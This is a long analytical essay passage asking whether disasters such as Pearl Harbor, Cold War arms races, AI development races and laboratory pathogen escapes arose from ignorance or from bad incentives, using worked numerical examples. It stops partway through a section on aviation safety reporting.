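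### Pearl Harbor

On 7 December 1941 Japan made a surprise attack on the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii. American intelligence could read top-secret Japanese codes and usually predict Japan's diplomatic moves, so some people suspected criminal negligence by officers in the Pacific, or even a plot by President Roosevelt. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter gave a different explanation in *Pearl Harbor* (1962), which strongly influenced Fischhoff.

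Wohlstetter argued that the useful signals were buried in "noise", a mass of incomplete and conflicting information. According to History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*, other intelligence suggested that Japan might attack Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines. Earlier false alarms had made the Americans less alert, and planners found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it couldn't hope to win. Fischhoff quotes her remark that after the event a signal is "always crystal clear".

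An attack can remain unlikely even after a real warning sign, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the chance of an attack in any month is 1 per cent. A certain kind of radio message comes before 80 per cent of attacks, but also appears in 10 per cent of months with no attack. In 1,000 months, analysts can expect about 8 messages that precede an attack and 99 that don't. An analyst who receives one should therefore put the chance of an attack at 8 in 107, or about 7.5 per cent. A historian who starts from the attack will find the message in the archive and may never look for the 99 false alarms.

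Wohlstetter's account sounds like a case of ignorance, but others have classified it differently. The New York Sun's obituary, *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94, Defense Analyst*, sums up her conclusion as "organizational ineptitude". In an article for the CIA, also called *Pearl Harbor*, A. R. Northridge emphasises national stereotypes and wishful thinking. If American officers underestimated Japan partly because they wanted to, their ignorance was partly motivated.

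The economist Thomas Schelling gave a wider list of the causes of surprise in a foreword to Wohlstetter's book, quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018). He included dangers that occur to nobody, but also dangers that everyone assumes someone else is dealing with, procrastination, and decisions delayed by internal disagreement. He added that people tend to hold back until they are certain the crisis has come, and by then they have usually missed their chance. So a government's surprise at an attack doesn't show that it lacked information.

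### When nobody could have known

People also make the opposite mistake, calling a disaster unforeseeable to excuse people who had been warned. The claim can be true and still be a poor excuse. In the radio example, nobody could have predicted the attack, because the message only raised its probability to 7.5 per cent. But if an attack would do 100 units of damage and a month of effective precautions would cost 2, the commander had reason enough to take them, because the expected damage was 7.5 units.

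The same distinction applies to Challenger. NASA's managers didn't know that the shuttle would break apart, and Vaughan may be right that they sincerely thought the risk was acceptable. But engineers had warned about the danger of the cold the night before the launch.

Some psychological evidence bears on who makes this mistake. The Association for Psychological Science's *Negative Outcomes Spur the Depressed to Say ‘I Saw It Coming’* describes a study that distinguished between judging an outcome foreseeable and judging it inevitable. Participants with few symptoms of depression rated bad outcomes as hardly foreseeable. Those with more symptoms were the ones who rated them as inevitable, perhaps because they felt helpless, although the researchers had thought people might call an outcome inevitable to relieve themselves of blame. This is only indirect evidence about officials after a disaster,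 who have stronger reasons to deny that they could have known, since their careers and legal positions may depend on it.

Critics of a decision are likely to exaggerate what people knew at the time, and the decision-makers are likely to understate it. A historian therefore can't correct for hindsight simply by assuming that everyone knew less than it now seems.

### Choosing "the" cause

Even with a complete record of what everyone believed, people could disagree about what caused a disaster. A person sends an email by clicking a button, but the email also depends on the electricity that powers the laptop. In ordinary life we mention only the click. Philosophers often count everything an effect depends on as equally a cause, a view Bebb and Beebee call "egalitarian" in *Causal selection and egalitarianism*.

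*Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe, 2009) argues that people choose a cause by imagining how things could have gone differently, and that they mostly imagine changing whatever departed from a norm, either because it was unusual or because it was wrong. In an experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser, a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, though only assistants are allowed to. The receptionist then has no pen to take an important message. People tend to say that the professor caused the problem, although it depended just as much on the assistant. Researchers disagree about whether this is a sensible way to use the word "cause" or a bias that comes from wanting to blame someone.

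People's views of what is normal or acceptable affect disputes about what caused a catastrophe. Someone who regards rivalry between great powers as normal will say that the Castle Bravo accident happened because the scientists were wrong about lithium-7. Someone who thinks no country should test hydrogen bombs will say it happened because of the arms race. They may agree on every fact, and on what would have happened if either factor had been absent.

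Professional investigators have expectations about what causes accidents. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) examined eight accident investigation manuals. All eight treated accidents as chains of causes and effects, sometimes complicated ones, and generally directed attention to people, technology, organisation and information. The paper concluded that the causes investigators find reflect the assumptions they start with, and that people then try to fix those causes. IChemE, a professional body for chemical engineers, has published a similar warning that the models behind investigations are rarely explicit.

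Lundberg and his co-authors studied manuals, but they didn't test how much verdicts change when teams with different manuals investigate the same accident. The Aloha Airlines accident suggests that verdicts can differ a good deal. American investigators blamed the airline's maintenance programme for missing the damage, while Downer, who was interested in the limits of engineering knowledge, blamed a reasonable but mistaken theory of how cracks spread.

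An inquiry's recommendations are not a reliable guide to what caused a disaster. In *What you find is not always what you fix*, Lundberg and colleagues (2010) note that earlier research found cognitive and political biases in the choice of remedies, and they argue that other factors also influence that choice. An inquiry may recommend more training, for example, only because everyone would accept that remedy.

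### When causes have no shares

Giving each cause a percentage can sometimes settle these arguments. The philosopher Elliott Sober's *Apportioning causal responsibility* (1988) begins with the question of whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity, which classical physics can answer. If gravity alone would give the particle 3 units of acceleration and electricity alone would give it 5 in the same direction, the two together give it 8, and gravity contributes 3 of them whether or not the electrical force is there.

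The causes of a disaster may not add up like this. Suppose a chemical plant has a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophic leak. The managers don't know which valves are weak, and their bonuses depend on output. If they learn which valves are weak, the risk falls only to 18 per cent, because repairs would still cost them their bonuses. If only the bonuses change, to reward safety rather than output, the risk falls to 15 per cent, because the managers want to make repairs but don't know where to start. If both change, they repair the right valves, and the risk falls to 2 per cent.

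| | Incentives unchanged | Incentives fixed |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge unchanged** | 20% | 15% |
| **Knowledge fixed** | 18% | 2% |

Fixing both knowledge and incentives is worth 18 points, but how much each fix contributes depends on which comes first, and nothing about the plant determines the order. If knowledge comes first, it contributes 2 points and incentives contribute the other 16. If incentives come first, they contribute 5 and knowledge contributes the other 13. Counting each fix as if it came first gives a total of only 7 points, and counting each as if it came second gives 29.

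The knowledge and incentive counterfactuals could mislead us here, because fixing either problem alone leaves most of the risk. Someone who applied them carelessly might conclude that neither ignorance nor incentives mattered much, although fixing both would remove nine-tenths of the risk.

We can still divide the credit by averaging over the two possible orders, which gives 7.5 points to knowledge and 10.5 to incentives. Economists call this the Shapley value. A court might find it a reasonable way to divide damages between two companies, because the shares add up to the total and don't depend on which company is counted first. But it isn't a basis for choosing a policy. If the plant's owners pay for an inspection because knowledge is "worth" 7.5 points, they will gain 2 points with the current bonuses, or 13 if the bonuses have already changed.

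### Which change to make next

Asking which change would lower the risk most from here is more useful than asking for the root cause. At the plant as it stands, changing the bonuses would lower the risk by 5 points, while the inspection would lower it by 2. At a similar plant that has already changed its bonuses, the inspection would lower the risk most, by 13 points. Two people who disagree about the root cause can often agree on which change would help most, and when they can't, they are at least disagreeing about something they could test.

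The next step also depends on what is likely to happen later. Suppose there is a probability *q* that someone else will soon reform the bonuses, whatever the owners do. The inspection is then worth an average of 2(1 − *q*) + 13*q* = 2 + 11*q* points, or 5.3 points if *q* is 30 per cent. So information that would do little good today may still be worth gathering if reform is reasonably likely.

Sometimes one cause produces another, and it is then reasonable to call the first one the root cause. The figure of 15 per cent assumes that the managers remain ignorant after their bonuses change. But if they were ignorant only because they had avoided looking, the new bonuses would lead them to inspect the valves themselves, and the risk might fall to nearly 2 per cent. Anyone who calls incentives the root cause for this reason is predicting what people will learn once their rewards change, and needs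 evidence for that prediction.

### Better evidence from case studies

Case studies are still useful despite these problems, but historians should rely where they can on records from before the event. Shortly before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various outcomes, such as a meeting with Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their estimates. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they thought had happened, and lower ones to events they thought hadn't. Officials who testify after a disaster have much more at stake than these participants did. Petrov's explanation of why he doubted the satellite alarm also calls for some caution, because he gave it after he knew that no missiles had come.

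Documents from the time don't rely on memory, but a historian can still pick out the one memo that proved right. Exxon's climate projections are good evidence partly because Supran and colleagues counted the less accurate ones too. When judging a single decision, it helps to know what else the decision-maker read that week.

When judging the warnings before Pearl Harbor and COVID-19, it also matters how many similar warnings had proved false, since an expert who predicts a disaster every year will eventually be right. Gambles that ended well matter too. If fifty companies skip the same safety check and one has an explosion, we can't tell how dangerous the decision was by studying only that company.

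Historians can also write down what each explanation predicts before they read the records. If ignorance was to blame, they should find that people had not heard of the danger or did not believe in it, and changed course once convinced. If incentives were to blame, they should find that people discussed the danger and carried on, while others who knew as much but had less to gain behaved more safely. Fischhoff worries that without a discipline like this, the past seems unsurprising, so we test our theories only weakly and find little reason to change them.

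Near misses need particular care because many leave no record. Scott Sagan had to search for near-accidents unknown to outsiders. Workers who correct their own mistakes may see no reason to report them, a possibility that Tjerk van der Schaaf and Lisette Kanse investigated in the chemical industry for *IRIA 2002* (2002), a volume of papers on accident reporting. Suppose a plant has 100 near misses, 40 from faulty equipment and 60 from human error. Sensors record all 40 equipment faults, but workers report only 10 of their errors. Equipment faults then make up 80 per cent of the recorded near misses, although they caused only 40 per cent of the actual ones.

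## Arms races that began from mistaken beliefs

Some arms races began because one side was wrong about the other, and in a few of them someone later discovered the mistake. If ignorance drove the race, it should have slowed once leaders accepted the correction. If rivalry drove it, leaders should have found another reason to continue. If people who gained from the race had helped create the mistake, they should have resisted the correction. If the inertia of large organisations drove it, the work should have continued mainly because it already had staff, factories and a budget.

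To judge whether mistaken beliefs caused an arms race, we can ask what the countries would have built if they had still been rivals but had known the truth about each other. This is more informative than asking what they would have built if their interests had been aligned. Countries with aligned interests would have little reason to build weapons against each other, whatever they believed, so nearly every arms race would count as caused by bad incentives under that second test.

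### The German bomb

The Allies had good reason to fear a German atomic bomb. According to HistoryNet, Germany began uranium research two years before the United States, and when the Allies attacked a Norwegian plant that made heavy water for reactors, the Germans quickly rebuilt it. But according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Germans had concluded before 1943 that an attempt to build a bomb would probably fail, and they never set up an industrial programme like the American one.

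British scientists knew by the summer of 1943 that Germany wouldn't get a bomb, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but they made little effort to tell the Americans, who didn't accept what they did hear. A team of soldiers and scientists called the Alsos mission followed the Allied armies through Europe and captured German papers in Strasbourg in November 1944, eight months before the first American bomb test. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes the mission's scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, who later called the papers irrefutable evidence that Germany had no atomic weapons.

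Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, writes in his 1985 article *Leaving the bomb project* that he had wanted the bomb only so that the Allies could threaten to retaliate if Germany used one. When he learned in late 1944 that the Germans had long since given up trying to build one, he resigned and went back to England, as he recalls in *Joseph Rotblat* (Underwood, 2009). The Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* describes him as the only scientist who left the project for moral reasons.

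Others already had different reasons for building the bomb. In March 1944, Rotblat heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. According to CERN Courier, many scientists were coming to fear a postwar nuclear arms race more than a German bomb, yet few questioned whether to continue. Germany's surrender in May 1945 removed any remaining doubt about a German bomb, but the Trinity test went ahead in July.

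The mistaken belief was corrected very late, so this supports the incentives explanation less clearly than it seems to. Suppose a weapon costs 100 to develop, and is worth 150 to a country whose enemy is building one and 30 to a country whose enemy isn't. A government that knows from the start that its enemy isn't building one won't begin, but a government that finds out after spending 80 will finish, because the remaining 20 buys a weapon worth 30. By late 1944 the United States had already built its enormous uranium and plutonium plants.

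Knowing that Germany would fail to build an atomic bomb might have changed the American project early on, but it made little difference by 1944. Albert Einstein signed a letter in 1939 urging President Roosevelt to support uranium research. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) quotes a remark, published by Newsweek in 1947, in which he said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail. If American leaders had known this in 1942, they might have run a smaller or slower project. In 1944, the same knowledge led only one physicist to leave the project.

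### The missile gap

In the late 1950s the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief, boasting that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing the "missile gap".

American satellites then photographed the places where the missiles were expected to be. In September 1961 a National Intelligence Estimate, the agreed view of the American intelligence agencies, put the Soviet force at only 10 to 25 launchers. Even that was too high. Emery-Xu and colleagues put the true figures at 4 Soviet missiles and 40 American ones, so the missile gap was in America's favour.

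They also say that the United States had produced over 1,000 intercontinental missiles by 1965. They use the case to show how secrecy can worsen a race, since the Americans might not have built so many if they had known the truth. But on these figures, about 96 per cent of the American missiles were built after the mistake was corrected.

A defender of the ignorance view can reply that missiles take years to build, so some of the later ones came from earlier plans. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary for most of the 1960s, gave this view some support in a 1967 speech. He said the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about what the Soviet Union planned to build. The Americans could count existing Soviet missiles by satellite, but they also worried about how many there would be in five years.

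The political scientist Desmond Ball put more weight on domestic politics. In *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), he traced the size of the missile force to bargaining among the White House, the Pentagon, the Air Force and Congress. The Air Force also had an interest in a high estimate of Soviet strength, because it would operate the missiles the United States built in response. Its analysts may have been sincere, but they had less reason than others to look for mistakes.

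Ignorance therefore probably explains only part of the build-up. Accurate figures in 1958 would probably have made it smaller, but the figures of 1961 didn't stop it. Revealing the truth may also have been dangerous. In October 1961 an American official publicly described how far ahead the United States was, which exposed Khrushchev's bluff. Many historians think he sent missiles to Cuba the following year partly to make up for Soviet weakness.

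### The Soviet biological weapons programme

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a convention banning such weapons. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its own programme. Part of it operated in closed cities that Emery-Xu and colleagues say were missing from most maps and off limits to ordinary Soviet citizens.

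Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, which ran much of the Soviet biological weapons programme under civilian cover, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were also violating the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention provided for no routine inspections, so they could not easily check. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff has argued that the FBI fed Moscow false reports of a continuing American programme, which may have strengthened the mistaken belief.

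Alibek visited American sites in December 1991 and concluded that there was no such programme. He says his superiors wanted the delegation's report to claim otherwise. He soon left Biopreparat and emigrated to the United States. Like Rotblat, he stopped when he learned that the enemy didn't have the weapon, while his superiors had other reasons to continue. His account is a defector's memoir, though, and is better evidence of what officials like him believed than of what the Politburo believed in 1972.

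If Soviet leaders had known that the Americans had really stopped, they would have lost their defensive reason for the programme, but they might have found it even more attractive to be the only country with the weapons. Whether they would have stopped too depends on which of the two games from the start of this report they were playing. A country that trusts its rival to hold back will also hold back in the coordination game, but will cheat in the prisoner's dilemma. The Soviet Union expanded its programme just after Nixon publicly gave up the American one, which suggests a prisoner's dilemma, but leaders who disbelieved him might have done the same in a coordination game.

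The Soviet Union collapsed within weeks of Alibek's visit, so it is impossible to tell what the correction would have done by itself.

### Why rivals don't just tell each other the truth

Khrushchev lied about his missiles, and Soviet officials disbelieved a true American statement about germ weapons. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explained why states so often lie to and disbelieve each other. War is destructive, so both sides would do better to agree on roughly the outcome they expect from fighting, and Fearon asked why they sometimes can't.

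Suppose two countries, North and South, dispute land worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, which would cost each of them 10. Fighting is then worth 40 to each, so both prefer any division that gives each side between 40 and 60.

One reason North and South may still fight is private information. Say North has a secret weapon that raises its chance of winning to 80 per cent. Fighting is now worth 70 to North, so it demands at least 70. South still thinks its chances are even and refuses to accept less than 40. No division satisfies both. If South knew about the weapon, it would accept as little as 10, and they could agree.

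North can't solve this by saying it is strong, because it would say the same if it were weak. Showing the weapon might convince South, but South could then prepare a defence. So each side has a reason to misrepresent what it knows and to disbelieve the other.

The other main reason is a commitment problem. Suppose neither country has secrets, and both know that North's chance of winning will rise from 50 to 80 per cent next year. North will then be able to demand at least 70, leaving South with at most 30, whereas South would get 40 by fighting today. North would promise never to ask for more than half, but South has no reason to believe that promise, and may attack even though both sides agree on every fact.

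Better intelligence can help with private information, but it can't solve a commitment problem. Inspections can help to enforce an agreement that does. The missile gap can be read as involving both problems. Satellites exposed Khrushchev's bluff about how many missiles the Soviet Union had, but they couldn't show that it would stay behind, and it did build a large missile force later in the 1960s.

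### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

The countries in Fearon's account would benefit from seeing each other's strength. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) reached a different result for teams racing to build powerful artificial intelligence.

Each team in the model has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

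Suppose two teams have enmity 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. A team that lowers its safety from 1 to 0.9 raises its chance of winning by about 5 percentage points. But it already had a 50 per cent chance of winning safely, and the new 10 per cent risk of disaster if it wins reduces that by 5 points. It gains nothing, so both teams stay fully safe.

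A close race becomes very dangerous if the competitors know one another's capabilities. Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.3 and its rival 1.1. The leader cannot raise its safety level above 0.2 without falling behind a rival that takes no precautions. At that level, the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If the leader knew only its own capability, it would choose a safety level of 0.65, and the chance would be 35 per cent.

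The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these average chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity | Highest possible capability | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Each team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Knowing the rival's capability raises the risk in the first and third rows but lowers it in the last. In the first row, enmity has a larger effect than this knowledge. Hiding the rival's capability lowers the risk from 42 to 33 per cent, while halving the enmity lowers it to 23 per cent without any secrecy.

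Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that the more capable team always wins this race, whereas real research involves luck. They add a measure of "decisiveness", *m*. If one team's score *c* − *s* is higher by *d*, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−*md*)), where e is about 2.718. A team with a lead of 0.2 has a 55 per cent chance of winning when *m* is 1 and a 98 per cent chance when *m* is 20.

When decisiveness (*m*) is low, cutting corners adds little to a team's chance of winning, so even teams that know they are close have less reason to do it. Teams that find out they are far apart also compete less, so knowing the rival's capability makes the race safer unless decisiveness is high. In the plotted example, this knowledge starts to make the race more dangerous at an *m* of about 6, where a lead of 0.2 wins 77 per cent of the time. The race in the model is also more dangerous when the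 loser's carelessness can cause a disaster too, because each side then gets less of the benefit of its own caution.

In October 1957 the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik, the first satellite. President Eisenhower, who had not been in a hurry, sped up the American programme, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret by 1990 without provoking its rivals to build their own.

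Sputnik also showed Americans that they had underestimated Soviet progress, as the first Soviet atomic bomb had done earlier. According to Houghton, American experts thought 1953 was the earliest likely date for that bomb, but the Soviet Union tested it almost four years before then. Within months of the test, President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb. Learning the truth is likely to calm an arms race only when people have been overestimating their rival.

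Rivals usually need information about each other to check that an agreement is working, but neither model lets the teams make an agreement. The models therefore don't show that rivals should withhold information from each other. Both also assume that every team knows exactly how dangerous it is to skimp on safety, so they show how a race can end in disaster without any ignorance of the danger, but not how often real races do. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find an even starker case, in which companies in a large enough market race towards a technology even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them.

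### Racing in an experiment

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a race when they know the risk. They paired online participants and told each to act as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each.

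A winner who had chosen Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. Players had to pass a comprehension test, and their screens showed their current risk in each round.

The rules give each player a strong incentive to choose Unsafe occasionally. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe tie and earn 59 each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins and stands to get about 110. Even when the maximum risk is 90 per cent, one Unsafe round in nine carries only a 10 per cent chance of losing everything, so the average payoff is about 99. But if both players choose Unsafe in every round, they tie and their average payoff is only about 7 each.

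The 338 people in the main analysis chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 than at 60, but they weren't. People's willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices.

The odds that a player chose Unsafe were more than twice as high when the rival had just done so. The effect in the paper's title is weaker. After rounds in which both had played Safe, players who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was barely significant in one analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). The researchers found both patterns by exploring the data after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against treating either pattern as proof of cause and effect.

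The players knew the odds and often took the risk anyway, as the incentives explanation predicts. However, every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the risk-taking came from competition. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a real disaster could hurt everyone. And because all the players could see their rival's progress, we can't tell whether hiding it would have made them more careful.

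## Laboratory accidents and why they recur

Laboratory workers have been catching the diseases they study since at least 1885. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) describes an early investigation of 50 cases of laboratory typhoid, six of them fatal. Investigators traced the route of infection in 23 cases, and in 16 of those the worker had drawn liquid into a glass tube by mouth. Once people knew this, the remedy was a cheap mechanical pipette.

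Some laboratory accidents keep happening even though the hazards are well known. If ignorance causes them, we would expect each serious leak to involve a danger that the staff didn't understand, and leaks of that kind to stop once someone explains the danger. If incentives cause them, we would expect to find that people knew about the fault and left it because repairing it would have been worse for them than the leak. If complexity causes them, we would expect small failures to combine in unexpected ways, even in well-run laboratories. And if incentives produce the ignorance, we would expect the people responsible to leave accidents unrecorded and obstruct anyone who investigates.

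### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, people in the south of Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million, began dying of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while American agencies suspected a military microbiology site in the city. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, largely settled the question by working out where the victims had been. Of 66 patients whose movements they could reconstruct, 57 had spent their days in a strip about 4 kilometres long that began at the military site. Livestock had died in six villages farther along the same line. The wind blew in that direction on Monday 2 April and rarely did so again that month. Five patients who lived and worked elsewhere had attended reservist classes next to the site that began that Monday.

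The paper lists 66 deaths. Ken Alibek, a former Biopreparat official, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. The Russian government said in the early 1990s that it would investigate, but it had published no results when the paper appeared.

According to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, the military didn't tell even the local health authorities, who might have saved more lives. Doctors identified anthrax on 11 April, and at least 21 people had died by the end of that day, according to the dates in Meselson's table. The KGB later confiscated the hospital records. The National Security Archive recounts that Meselson at first doubted there had been an accident. In 1988, he and some of his colleagues still found the story about the meat plausible.

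As far as anyone knows, nobody gained from the forgotten filter. The secrecy is easier to explain by incentives, because admitting the accident would have drawn attention to a weapons programme the Soviet Union had promised not to have.

### SARS and brucellosis

SARS, a severe lung disease, killed hundreds of people in the epidemic that ended in mid-2003. The virus then escaped from laboratories in Singapore that August, in Taiwan in December and in Beijing the following April. Blacksell and colleagues count one infection in each of the first two escapes and 11 in Beijing, where about 700 more people may have had contact with the virus. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, another review, counts only four from the Beijing laboratory, perhaps because it leaves out people infected outside it. It also says the Taiwanese laboratory operated at the highest level of containment.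 Blacksell and colleagues attribute all three escapes to procedural errors and cite a report that the World Health Organization thought breaches of safety rules had probably caused the Beijing outbreak.

Nobody working with SARS in 2004 could have thought it harmless. The researchers also had a strong reason to be careful, since they would usually be the first to fall ill. But rare slips add up. If one procedure in 10,000 infects the person doing it, a worker who carries out 200 a year has a 2 per cent chance of infection that year. That is small enough to forget about, yet 50 such workers can expect one infection a year between them. More training might make slips rarer. So would keeping the virus in fewer laboratories, but no individual worker can decide that.

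The largest of these accidents happened in mid-2019 in Lanzhou, in north-western China, where a vaccine factory used expired disinfectant and *Brucella* bacteria escaped. The bacteria cause brucellosis, a feverish illness that people usually catch from livestock. State media reported more than 6,000 positive tests by November 2020, and Blacksell and colleagues give a total of 10,528 infections.

The published cause is again a procedural error, which doesn't explain why the disinfectant was out of date. Someone may have forgotten to check it, which would be an ordinary lapse, or may have wanted to avoid buying more, which would be a case of bad incentives.

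### The drains at Pirbright

The records are much fuller for the leak at Pirbright, in southern England. In August 2007 foot-and-mouth disease, which affects cattle, sheep and pigs, appeared on farms near a site where two organisations worked with the virus. The Institute for Animal Health was a publicly funded research centre, and Merial was a company that grew the virus in 6,000-litre batches to make vaccine. Officials had hundreds of animals killed and restricted the movement of livestock, according to The Independent's *Government lab blamed for foot-and-mouth*.

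The official inquiry, *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus* (Spratt, 2007), suspected that the virus escaped through the drains and found no serious fault in the laboratories' air filters. Merial disinfected its liquid waste, but at that scale some live virus probably survived. The waste then ran through old, leaking pipes, shared with the institute, to a plant that treated it again. Heavy rain fell on 20 July, and contractors' lorries working on the site may have carried contaminated soil past the farms. Spratt considered this the most likely explanation but warned that it might never be proved.

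The accident partly fits Perrow's account, because the rain, the lorries and the surviving virus were each manageable alone. But the drains were a known weak point. Government inspectors treated them as part of the containment system because they knew live virus might get in. Merial's site director knew that it probably did, but the institute's safety officer apparently didn't. According to Spratt, the pipes had been a concern for several years, and the institute, Merial and Defra, the government department responsible, had discussed replacing them but hadn't found the money.

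According to the World Socialist Web Site (2007), a partisan outlet, Merial had written to Defra about the drains in July 2004, and the minister later admitted that the company and the institute had long disputed who should pay. To see how such a dispute can last, suppose the repair costs 100 and each tenant expects to lose 80 without it, not counting the farmers' losses, which neither tenant considers. Neither gains by paying alone. Both would gain by splitting the bill, but each can hope that the other will give in and pay more.

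Defra, as the regulator, could have ended the argument, but it was also the institute's biggest customer. A parliamentary committee's *Sixth Report* quotes the head of another inquiry, who thought an independent regulator that had seen Merial's letters would have made sure the drains worked. Merial's site director was also its lead safety officer, so the same person had to weigh safety against production.

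Money was available for other things, including a £121 million plan to rebuild the site. The UK government's *Foot and Mouth Review 2007* says the plan was agreed in 2005, after a 2002 report had called the facilities shabby. The parliamentary committee noted a similar pattern in the United States, where a federal institute had in some cases paid to build laboratories but not to maintain them. According to Christian Today's *Report says foot and mouth blamed on 'shabby' lab*, the review also blamed a "creeping degradation of standards". This resembles the normalisation of deviance at NASA. The article says the review also mentioned a second accidental leak that November. Spratt's explanation of the first leak had been public for about two months by then.

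Pirbright is the clearest case for the incentives view, because the people who could have paid for new pipes had known about the old ones for years. Telling the institute's safety officer about the virus might still have helped.

### Two disputed outbreaks

In 1977 an H1N1 influenza virus reappeared in China and the Soviet Union and spread around the world. It closely resembled strains from about 1950, which is hard to explain if it had been circulating and evolving in the meantime. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) includes it among seven well-studied laboratory incidents. Other researchers think the source is at least as likely to have been a vaccine trial that used a live virus less weakened than the people running it believed. The difference matters here because a trial would have been a deliberate decision based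 on a mistaken belief, while a leak could have come from any of the causes above.

The origin of COVID-19 is unresolved. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) says a laboratory incident likely caused the pandemic, while Fierce Biotech's *Trump's new executive order targets gain-of-function research, citing unsupported 'lab leak' theory* calls that claim unsupported in its headline. Until the origin is established, the pandemic can't count as evidence that laboratories are dangerous or that they are safe.

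### Why nobody knows the accident rate

Blacksell and colleagues searched journals, news reports and specialist databases in English, Chinese and German for accidents between 2000 and September 2021. They found 309 infections among laboratory workers and students, eight of them fatal, and 16 pathogen escapes, 12 of which reached the outside world. Procedural errors accounted for 69 per cent of the infections.

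These figures reflect reporting more than risk. The United States had 238 of the 309 infections, probably because Americans report and investigate more of them. One American *Salmonella* outbreak, mostly among students and laboratory staff, accounted for 109. The search depended on voluntary reports and, according to the review, may have found only "the tip of the iceberg". *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, a later review by Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues from the same group, extended the period by only about three years but found 712 infections. Most of that increase probably comes from differences in what the two reviews looked for and counted.

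American laboratories must report releases of certain dangerous pathogens. According to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, they reported 639 from 2004 to 2010, but only 11 involved an infection, and none of those infections was fatal or spread to anyone else. A list of infections therefore leaves out nearly all the reported releases. According to the same paper, there is no official count of the world's laboratories at the second-highest containment level. Without one, even a complete list of accidents wouldn't give a worldwide accident rate.

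Some of this ignorance is innocent. A technician with a fever may have caught it outside the lab, and Spratt couldn't say for certain how the virus left Pirbright. But scientists also have reasons to stay silent. They advance by publishing results, and reporting a spill may stop their work for a month while a rival carries on. It may also bring blame, an inspection or bad publicity. It is unclear how many accidents come from haste, since none of the four cases offers good evidence of a rush to publish, but the evidence about silence is stronger.

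Punishing laboratories for the accidents they report can make the problem worse. Suppose one laboratory has 40 accidents a year and reports 36 of them, while another has 60 and reports 6. A regulator who relies on the reports will penalise the safer laboratory, and both will learn to report less. The managers then have less reason to look for faults, a form of strategic ignorance, and the regulator has no reliable figures to challenge them with.

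### What aviation does differently

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about their approach. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

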